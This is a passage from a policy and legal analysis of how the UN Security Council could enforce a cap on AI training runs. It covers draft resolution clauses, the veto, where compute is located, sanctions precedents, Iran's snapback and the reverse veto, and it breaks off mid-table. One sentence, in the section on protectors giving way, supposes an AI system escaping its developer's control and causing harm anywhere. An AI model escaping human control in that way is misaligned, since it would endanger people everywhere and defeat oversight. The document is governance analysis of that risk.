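7. (revised) *Decides that, if the Secretary-General reports that the run has not stopped, the host state shall within ten days surrender the listed chips for storage abroad under international supervision, and that nobody shall destroy them without a further decision of the Council.* At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million. If the accusation proves false, the UN can return stored chips. A permanent member could block their destruction, but they would stay out of the host state's hands while the measures lasted.

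11. *Decides that these measures shall not apply to the computing that inspectors confirm is necessary for hospitals, water, electricity, emergency services and payments, up to the capacity stated in the annex.* The ceiling stops the host state from calling the whole cluster a hospital system. Until inspectors arrive, suppliers would have to rely on customer records. Iraq is a warning against making each user ask permission: for years any member of the sanctions committee could hold up a civilian contract, until in 2002 the Council let goods through unless they were on a list for review.

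12. *Requests the Secretary-General to appoint an independent reviewer, who shall give any company named in the annex the reasons for its listing and decide within fourteen days of an application whether to recommend its removal; and decides that a recommended removal shall take effect unless the sanctions committee rejects it by consensus.* The Council has had a similar official, the Ombudsperson, for its Al-Qaida list since 2009, and Kadi came off the list after she reviewed his case. Al-Dulimi had only a "focal point" for requests, which the Swiss government itself admitted did not protect him satisfactorily. A working review would not replace the courts, but it would give judges less reason to intervene.

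13. *Decides that each State shall provide a remedy for damage that its authorities cause by applying these measures to a person or facility not listed in the annex.* Governments asked to order a shutdown or send aircraft may refuse to accept this paragraph. Without it, the owner of a wrongly disabled cluster would depend on the domestic law of whichever state had disabled it.

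## Would the veto block a mandate in the cases that matter most?

The draft resolution now limits the use of force, exempts hospitals and provides for review, but the Security Council still has to adopt it. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, are permanent members and can veto any mandate against themselves, so the veto objection is decisive for them. For other host states, its weight depends on who would protect them in the Council, how much compute they have, and whether suppliers could cut them off without a mandate.

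### How the Council votes

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires nine of the Council's fifteen members to vote in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since the 1940s the Council has counted only a vote against as a veto, although the text, read literally, would also let a permanent member defeat a draft by abstaining. South Africa challenged this practice in the Namibia case, because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained on the resolution that sent the case to the International Court of Justice. The court rejected the challenge in 1971.

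Suppose the Council votes on the draft resolution against the hypothetical host state. The United States, Britain, France and seven elected members vote for it, while China, Russia and the other three elected members abstain. The draft passes because it has ten votes and no permanent member opposed it, and China and Russia must carry it out like everyone else. If China votes against it instead, the draft fails despite its ten votes. If China abstains but two of the elected supporters abstain too, the draft fails because it has only eight of the nine votes it needs.

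The sponsors would therefore need six elected members if China and Russia abstained, and would still need four if all five permanent members agreed. Seven elected members acting together can stop a resolution that every permanent member wants. This supports van den Herik's view that less powerful states need not always play a secondary role in the Council if they team up. Elected members can even adopt a resolution without any permanent member's vote, though they rarely do. They did so in December 1973 with resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference.

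Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement. If the host state were China, and other members wanted the Council to recommend that it admit inspectors, China would have to abstain and so could not veto the recommendation. But the rule does not cover Chapter VII, so China could veto an order to halt a training run on its own territory.

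The Council cannot authorize force against a permanent member without its consent, and this is deliberate. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill agreed that the great powers would let the Council discuss their disputes and recommend settlements, but would not submit to enforcement against their will. The arrangement is defensible because an air strike on a data centre in China or the United States would probably start a war between nuclear powers, and a Council that does nothing is better than one that can vote for such a war.

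Members have also paid little attention to the duty to abstain where it does apply. A March 2014 draft resolution on the referendum in Crimea did not invoke Chapter VII, yet Russia voted against it and the Council counted the vote as a veto.

### Where the compute is

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It based the estimate on customs records and domestic production figures. Britain, France and Russia have some of the rest, so all the countries without a veto together have less than 18 per cent.

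An earlier estimate showed compute as more concentrated. In a dataset of AI clusters compiled by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues in 2025 and published by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 per cent as of May that year. The difference does not necessarily mean that compute has since spread to other countries, because the dataset covered only clusters that researchers could identify, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the total, whereas the newer estimate is based on shipments. China's figure is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

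Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Countries without a veto could hold up to 18 per cent of that, or about 3 million. The cluster in the hypothetical case has 10,000 chips, roughly 0.06 per cent of the world total, so these countries could have up to three hundred clusters of that size between them.

Whether those clusters matter depends on what the United States and China are doing. While American and Chinese companies train much larger models, stopping a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a small country would barely reduce the danger. If both countries had stopped training larger models, the same run might be the most dangerous in the world. A mandate against a minor holder of compute therefore makes sense mainly as a way to protect a limit that the major holders already observe.

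These shares also count chips by location, and some chips are in a different country from their owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all five run data centres abroad. The distribution could change considerably if countries build what they have announced. The 2025 dataset lists a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 planned to build and run with American partners. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the campus would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s in 2030, more than Stanford counted in the whole world.

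### Four kinds of host state

A mandate against a permanent member cannot pass unless that member allows it. The American and Chinese clusters matter most, and suppliers have only limited control over them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But stopping exports does not switch off chips already installed, and a tenth of the world's compute is enough for many runs above the cap.

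Nobody has even that much leverage over the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip according to Stanford HAI, is best placed to slow it, but Taiwan relies on American support against China. Britain and France also have vetoes, but they buy most of their chips from American companies, so Washington could slow the growth of their compute without Council authorization. Russia has a veto too, but it has very little compute to disable.

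Japan, South Korea, Germany and Israel can all count on the United States for protection to some degree, and North Korea can count on Russia and usually China. In *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, Al-Jbori (2026) counts at least eight vetoes of draft resolutions about Gaza since October 2023. Most were American vetoes of drafts that Israel opposed.

Some of these countries plan large data centres, including a proposed 3-gigawatt site in South Korea listed in the 2025 dataset. But their chips are mostly American, which makes a mandate less useful. If Washington wanted a Japanese cluster stopped, it could probably get its way without a vote by threatening to withhold chips, software and maintenance. Otherwise, it could veto the mandate. A mandate would help only if the protector wanted to act but lacked the means, or wanted the Council to take the blame for putting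 pressure on an ally. North Korea also has a protector but, as far as anyone knows, has too few advanced chips to matter.

**Some states host data centres owned by foreign companies**, including Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The owner's home government can often act on such a data centre without the Council, because it can give the owner orders. It can also control who gets the chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the United States announced a rule on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

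A mandate would matter if the host state took over the data centre. Suppose a Gulf government nationalized an American company's data centre, expelled its engineers and started its own training run. The company might still be able to lock the chips remotely. If it couldn't, the United States would need either force or the host state's cooperation, and would have a strong reason to vote for a mandate. China and Russia might regard the resolution as a way to recover American property, and whether they abstained rather than vetoed it would depend on their relations with the host state. The UAE has good relations with both.

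The Security Council could pass a mandate against a state that no permanent member was willing to defend, as it did against Iraq after Iraq invaded a neighbour in 1990. But such a state is unlikely to have a cluster that matters. A government that wants 10,000 advanced chips normally needs an American export licence or a Chinese supplier, so it is already on good terms with one of the two countries. Smuggling is the main exception. Epoch AI thinks 660,000 chips reached China despite export controls, so smuggling can happen on a large scale, though few governments have China's money and contacts.

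India is hard to place because it has no treaty ally among the permanent members. Reliance Industries plans a 1-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar, Gujarat, for which the 2025 dataset lists about 450,000 Nvidia chips. The Soviet Union vetoed three draft resolutions on India's war with Pakistan in December 1971, and today the United States, France and Russia all seek close ties with India. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council unanimously condemned both in resolution 1172 but imposed no sanctions on either. For a country of India's size, good relations with several permanent members probably give as much protection as a formal alliance with one.

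### What the Council did with earlier accusations

The best test of these expectations is how the Council has treated states accused of breaking weapons treaties. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

| State | Board's finding | Council's response |
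|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned it in resolution 707, under the disarmament order already in force |
| Romania | 1992 | No action, as the new government had itself disclosed the old regime's secret plutonium work |
| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | Asked it in resolution 825 (1993) to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty; no resolution in 2003 |
| Libya | 2004 | Issued a presidential statement welcoming its decision to disarm |
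| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010, four of them with sanctions; no new resolution on the 2025 finding |
| Syria | 2011 | Closed discussion without an outcome |

Romania and Libya had admitted their violations, so the Council did not need to compel them. The other four states resisted. The Council acted firmly against Iraq, which had just lost a war, and against Iran after the 2005 finding. It did little about North Korea until that country tested missiles and a nuclear device in 2006, and it did nothing about Syria.

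Syria fits the protection argument almost exactly. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the IAEA Board's resolution and then opposed action in the Security Council. North Korea fits fairly well, since China resisted sanctions and abstained even on the mild resolution of 1993.

A permanent member does not always veto action against a state it protects. Russia was building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, and China bought Iranian oil, yet both voted for all four rounds of sanctions on Iran in exchange for weaker texts. Resolution 1737, for instance, exempted equipment for light-water reactors, which let Russia finish Bushehr. Sponsors of a compute resolution could offer similar concessions, such as exempting a permanent member's own data centres in the host state.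 Each exemption would leave some chips running, but a resolution covering most of a cluster would still be better than a veto.

By 2025 the bargain had collapsed. On 12 June the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China against. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The earlier UN sanctions returned that September through the snapback procedure, without any new agreement from Russia and China.

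The Board does not treat every offence alike either. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Its members could reasonably argue that South Korea had cooperated and that the amounts were trivial, but the Board would probably have treated a country with worse relations with Washington more harshly.

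#### Russia's biological weapons complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under Article VI, a party that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia was the first to use the article, in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

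The draft received only two votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. The result mostly shows that other governments did not believe Russia. The vote is more troubling as a precedent. An investigation of this kind looks like a Chapter VI measure, so the United States, as a party to the dispute, arguably should have abstained, but it voted. If a treaty capping AI training sent complaints to the Council in the same way, a permanent member accused of a secret training run would probably vote on whether to investigate.

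#### The chemical weapons investigators in Syria

In August 2015 the Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2016 the team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent.

On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the team's mandate. Two days later the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed an American draft on 16 November and, a day later, a Japanese draft to extend the mandate for only thirty days. China abstained on all three votes. Russia argued that the team's methods were poor, partly because the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. The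 criticism had some merit, but it did not require closing the team, since a short extension would have left time to improve the methods.

#### North Korea's sanctions

From 2006 to 2017 the Council unanimously adopted every resolution that sanctioned North Korea. In May 2022, after a series of missile launches, the United States proposed a resolution to tighten the sanctions, including those on oil. Thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. They argued that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to negotiations, which was consistent with the failure of the earlier ones.

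In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored compliance with the sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's mandate ended. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine.

A protector can therefore withdraw its consent after approving a measure. The draft resolution would be vulnerable to this because paragraph 10 ends the measures after twelve months unless the Council extends them. A permanent member that tolerated the mandate at first could veto the extension once the host state became useful to it.

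### When protectors gave way

Two Soviet votes on Iraq are strong evidence that having a powerful friend does not make a state safe. The Soviet Union had a friendship treaty with Iraq from 1972 and was its main arms supplier, yet it voted to authorize force against Iraq in November 1990 and for the disarmament order the following April. Mikhail Gorbachev cared more about improving relations with the United States and getting Western economic help than about Saddam Hussein.

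The Council's action on Syria in 2013 is more surprising, because Russia and China had already vetoed three drafts on Syria since 2011. In resolution 2118 the Council determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria was a threat to international peace and security, and it ordered Syria to give them up. So Al-Jbori is wrong, at least about chemical weapons, to write that the Council never agreed that Syria had met the Article 39 threshold. Russia voted for the resolution because the likely alternative was an American bombing campaign, and the resolution left Assad in power. Al-Jbori's broader argument, that such findings follow the permanent members' interests, still holds, because Russia changed its vote only after its interests changed.

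A protector may also give way because it fears its client's programme. This motive was weak in the Syrian case, since Russia had little reason to expect Assad to use sarin against Russians. But an AI system that escaped its developer's control could do harm anywhere, including in the protector's own hospitals and banks. China might want a neighbour's cluster dismantled if it thought the neighbour could not control what it was training. A protector would have this motive only if it believed in the danger, and the governments in the Council disagree about that.

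### If Washington and Beijing agree

Scher and colleagues start from a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a pact between the two without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by both to be strong enough to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

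Rivals have made such a deal before. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. That treaty let both keep their own weapons, but the MIRI draft would require today's rivals to stop their own most valuable training runs, which is a much larger concession.

Recent talks have been far more modest. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future rounds could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Yeni Şafak's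 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Of these subjects, the spread of weapons capabilities to non-state actors comes closest to a shared interest in restraining third parties.

In November Bessent described plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides set the next round for 27 November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents justified an alert.

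Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's name for AI). Neither leader announced a limit on AI training or a plan to enforce one against anyone else.

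The September summit came three days after Washington announced the new restrictions on chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports more promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks these modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A cap on training would give up the American lead. Trump told the General Assembly that month that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to Arab News.

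The two governments also disagree about the forum. China advocates a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, while Trump, VOA reports, opposes "any form of globalist regulation". If they ever agreed to restrain other countries, the United States would probably prefer export licences and bilateral pressure, and might go to the Council only if those failed.

A real agreement would change the prospects of a mandate, but differently for each kind of host state:

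- Against the United States and China themselves, the objection would hold as firmly as before. If China broke the cap, it could still veto the resolution, and the American remedy would be to end the agreement or resume its own training. Britain, France and Russia could also veto any order against themselves, but they have much less compute, and the two leaders could limit its growth by controlling supplies.
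- Against a state with no protector, the veto is already a weak objection. An agreement would make the mandate worth having, because a small cluster could then be the one that breaks a limit everybody else observes.
- Where the chips belong to foreign companies, the veto matters little as long as the owner controls the building, since its government can usually act alone. It matters if the host state takes control. China would then be less likely to defend the seizure if it had agreed to the same cap.
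- Against a state that a permanent member protects, the objection would become weaker without disappearing. An American government that had stopped its own largest training runs would have little reason to let an ally continue. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Moscow, which has few chips to lose and could sell its vote dearly. When the North Korea panel came up for renewal in 2024, China did not stand in the way, and Russia's vote was enough to close it.

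## Can the veto be avoided or written out in advance?

Governments have looked for ways around the veto since 1946. They have taken blocked cases to the General Assembly, asked the permanent members to promise restraint, and tried to abolish the veto by treaty for a single technology. In the case of Iran, they arranged for sanctions to return unless the Council voted to stop them. Only the Iran arrangement has restored binding measures over the objections of two permanent members, and both deny that the sanctions are back in force.

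### Taking the case to the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In 1950 the Security Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could then veto any further action, so on 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377 (V), Uniting for Peace, an American proposal, by 52 votes to 5 with two abstentions. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly may take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

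The Assembly's recommendations are not binding. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Assembly may recommend measures and organize peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned, but that coercive action is reserved for the Council. The Assembly therefore could not oblige a neighbour to cut the host state's electricity, and Article 103 of the Charter would not clearly protect a neighbour that broke a supply treaty to do so. Uniting for Peace also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the hypothetical training run is at most a threat to the peace. Even supporters of a broad reading would struggle to base an air strike on it.

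Economic measures are more promising. In May 1951, after finding that China had committed aggression in Korea, the Assembly recommended that states stop sending China and North Korea arms, petroleum and other strategic materials. A similar recommendation on AI chips would make it politically easier for exporting governments to refuse licences, which they can mostly do already. It would do little against a determined state. In February 2022 the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly on Ukraine, despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia ignored the demand.

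The sponsors would also need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which the Charter requires for recommendations on peace and security. The General Assembly committee's 79 to 57 vote in November 2026 on discussing non-military AI would have fallen short.

The General Assembly took a more modest approach in resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led and members adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022. After any veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The member that cast the veto gets priority on the speakers' list, and the Assembly invites the Council to submit a special report beforehand. The first debate, in June 2022, followed the Chinese and Russian vetoes on North Korea, and the same procedure led to the April 2026 debate on the Strait of Hormuz. A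 permanent member now has to defend its veto in public, but the veto stands. A 29-day training run might be half finished by the time the debate takes place.

### Promises of restraint

In 2015 France and Mexico asked the permanent members to suspend the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity. A group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct the same year, in which governments promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have joined the code, including France and Britain. Neither had cast a veto since 1989, so the promise required little change from them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

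These are political commitments, so a veto cast in breach of one would still defeat the draft. They also apply only to atrocities, so they don't cover a training run, even a reckless one. A new pledge for AI could cover, for example, any resolution based on an independent finding that a developer had lost control of a system. American practice suggests that such a pledge would probably do little to prevent vetoes. In September 2022 Joe Biden told the General Assembly that permanent members should use the veto only in rare, extraordinary situations, but each government can decide that its own situation qualifies. His government vetoed a draft on Gaza in October 2023 and others after that.

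### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto over punishment for violations of atomic energy controls. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. States would give up the right to build bombs, and violators would face immediate punishment. Baruch said "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," but his plan left the veto intact for all other matters.

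Baruch had added the punishments and the veto clause to an earlier American report. Dean Acheson, who had overseen that report, thought this was a mistake. He argued that if a great power seized the authority's plants, the others would have warning and would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rule. Baruch argued that a ban without a sure penalty would reassure nobody. Both arguments have merit, and the same disagreement would arise over a treaty capping AI training.

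Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. He defended the unanimity of the permanent members as a foundation of the United Nations. The Soviet Union also objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Without a veto, it could expect the American-led majority to outvote it on whether it had broken the rules.

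The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main provisions of the Baruch Plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission also suggested in its report that a violation might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence in Article 51. Scher and colleagues make the same claim about superintelligence in their draft treaty. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

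An AI treaty could try to avoid the veto in two ways. The parties could amend the Charter, but Article 108 requires every permanent member to ratify an amendment, so any of them could block it. The permanent members could instead promise in the AI treaty not to vote against enforcement. A member that broke this promise would violate the treaty, but the Council would still count its vote under Article 27(3), and the draft resolution would fail. This is partly why Baruch's plan needed its own authority. China would also have much the same complaint as Gromyko if an American-led majority could judge it while the United States kept its larger stock of chips.

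### How resolution 2231 reversed the vote

Snapback leaves the veto in place but changes the question on which the Council votes. The Council adopted resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, six days after Iran concluded a nuclear agreement with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records a unanimous vote on a text of 104 pages. The parts about sanctions worked as follows:

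1. **Lifting.** The earlier sanctions resolutions would end when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The Council did not have to vote again. The IAEA reported in January 2016.
2. **Complaint.** Any state participating in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". It did not need an inspector's finding.
3. **Vote.** The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft that would *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
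4. **Return.** If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
5. **Expiry.** If no state had restored the sanctions by 18 October 2025, the resolution would end and the Council would drop the subject.

The third step made the veto work in the accuser's favour. Russia could vote for a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, but France could veto it, and the sanctions would then return. By voting for resolution 2231, Russia and China consented to this ten years before the sanctions came back.

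The procedure was automatic on paper, but it still depended on agreement about who could start it. The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 but sent the Council a notification to start the procedure in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to take the matter further. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

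### The return of sanctions on Iran

France, Germany and Britain sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, saying Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits on its nuclear programme. Russia and China objected that the three had broken their own commitments, and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Britain answered, correctly, that resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. The objection has some moral force, since Iran began breaching the limits only after the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions. But nothing in the resolution removes the right to send a notification from a participant that is itself in breach.

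No member had proposed a draft, so South Korea, which held the presidency, put one to the vote on 19 September. Four members voted for it (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto (Mishra, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same margin. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in London).

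Russia and China reject this. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they and Iran hold that the notification was invalid, so all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. France, Britain, the United States and most other members hold that the sanctions are back and bind everyone. No court has ruled on the question, so each government acts on its own view, and Russia and China are two of the governments whose trade with Iran matters most.

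Russia and China have also used their position to stop the Council from supervising the restored sanctions. Under resolution 1737, a committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the sanctions and reports every ninety days. It decides by consensus, so it cannot act while Russia and China insist that it no longer exists. In March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. In response, Russia and China blocked the Council's whole programme for the month. The briefing went ahead after a procedural vote of 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). In April, Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

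By September the committee still had no chair. On the 10th, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council again, Nebenzia said that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later the United States proposed a one-year mandate for the panel of experts that would look for violations. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. They had also rejected all eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador said that the veto did not affect the sanctions themselves. That is legally correct, but resolution 2231 restored only the measures that could return without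 a decision. Appointing a chair, setting up a panel and updating the list all require a decision.

### A snapback for AI compute

The Council could adopt a similar resolution on the day an AI treaty came into force. It would set out measures against any party that broke the cap on training and suspend them for as long as the party complied. The main paragraph might read:

*Decides that, if the treaty's technical body reports that a State is hosting a training run above the agreed limit or has refused an inspection, the measures in paragraphs 4 to 6 shall apply to that State from 72 hours after the report, unless the Council decides otherwise; and that they shall end after ninety days unless the technical body reports that the breach continues.*

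Paragraphs 4 to 6 of the draft resolution would stop supplies, halt chips remotely and allow seizures at the border, all without force. Council members would be unlikely to agree to an air strike triggered by a technical report, and a strike would still need a separate vote.

Under the clause, measures start after 72 hours, because resolution 2231's thirty-day wait would be too long for a 29-day run. They are triggered by a technical finding, whereas in 2025 the trigger was the belief of three governments. Resolution 2231 offers a precedent for a technical trigger, since an IAEA report was enough to lift the sanctions in 2016. The new resolution should also give the technical body a secure budget and either appoint its leadership or allow replacements without a Council vote. Otherwise a protector could leave the body without a head, as Russia and China have done with the Iran committee.

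Many lawyers think that the Council cannot legally let another body determine a threat to the peace. With Iran, the Council was restoring measures it had already imposed on a named state, whereas here it would be deciding about unknown future offenders. The safest solution is for the Council to determine in advance that a confirmed breach of the cap, together with the spread of dangerous AI systems, would threaten the peace. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are precedents for such general findings. The technical body would then establish only the facts, and the Council could overrule it with a new resolution.

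### Why would a permanent member accept it?

Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because they wanted the agreement and the other parties would not sign without a guarantee. A permanent member might accept snapback against other countries for the same reason, but it would give up its power to protect friends later. The United States could not shield an ally that started a forbidden training run, and Russia could not shield North Korea. Russia and China may be less willing to accept such a clause again now that it has been used over their objections.

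For a permanent member, accepting snapback against itself is a much larger step. If the technical body accused China, China would need a Council resolution to keep its chips running. That would take nine votes, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. If the body accused the United States, then China or Russia could veto the resolution. The United States and China would each give its main rival a legal means of shutting down its AI industry. The United States would have more to lose, because it has far more AI compute.

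A permanent member might accept for the sake of reciprocity, giving up its own freedom to conduct dangerous training runs if it believed a rival's could kill its citizens. It would be more likely to do so if the trigger were a narrow technical fact and the chips could be switched on again. The superpowers accepted inspections of their missile sites in the late Cold War, which earlier leaders had thought intolerable. But the remedy in those treaties was withdrawal, and neither side agreed that a vote could disarm it. There would also be no way to enforce the measures against a permanent member that ordered its companies to keep the chips running. The likely result is therefore a resolution that exempts the permanent members' own territory. Other governments would object to the unequal treatment, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's separate rules for the five states that already had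 nuclear weapons.

### The reverse veto

Snapback also creates a danger for the state whose chips stop working. Once a measure with no end date is in force, the Council needs a new resolution to end it, which any permanent member can veto. The American international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto in 1993. A permanent member needs nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to start such a measure, but it can then keep the measure in force alone.

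Resolution 687, for example, tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports to disarmament, but in May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. France and Russia increasingly wanted to reward progress, but they could not do so without US agreement. Iraq had less reason to cooperate with inspectors if the reward might never come.

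The Council tried a compromise in resolution 1284 of December 1999. If Iraq cooperated with the new inspectors, the Council intended to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time. Each renewal of the suspension would have needed a vote, so the United States could have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal, much as in the later snapback procedure. Iraq refused. The trade sanctions ended on 22 May 2003, when the Council adopted resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent. By then the United States and Britain were occupying the country. The Council kept some restrictions on Iraq's civil nuclear work until December 2010, six years after the Iraq Survey Group's report.

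A reverse veto would do more damage to AI compute than to oil, which Iraq could still sell after twelve years of sanctions. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a permanent member could ruin a competitor's data centres by blocking their release for that long. The sanctions that returned against Iran in 2025 are also open to a reverse veto, because they have no end date and the United States, Britain or France could each block their removal.

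### End dates and shared keys

Caron suggested that the resolution that begins a measure could set a different voting rule for ending it. For example, nine votes could be enough to release the chips, even if a permanent member objected. Since 2000, the more usual remedy has been an end date. The Council limited its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months, and it lapsed in May 2001 after the two countries had made peace. An end date removes the reverse veto, but a protector can then veto an extension. Under the snapback clause above, the technical body's reports would extend the measures, so neither side could decide the matter with a veto, but the political pressure would move to the technical body.

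Governments could also build the decision into the chips. Here too the result depends on what happens when the people in charge disagree:

| Arrangement | If nobody can agree | Whom a single refusal helps |
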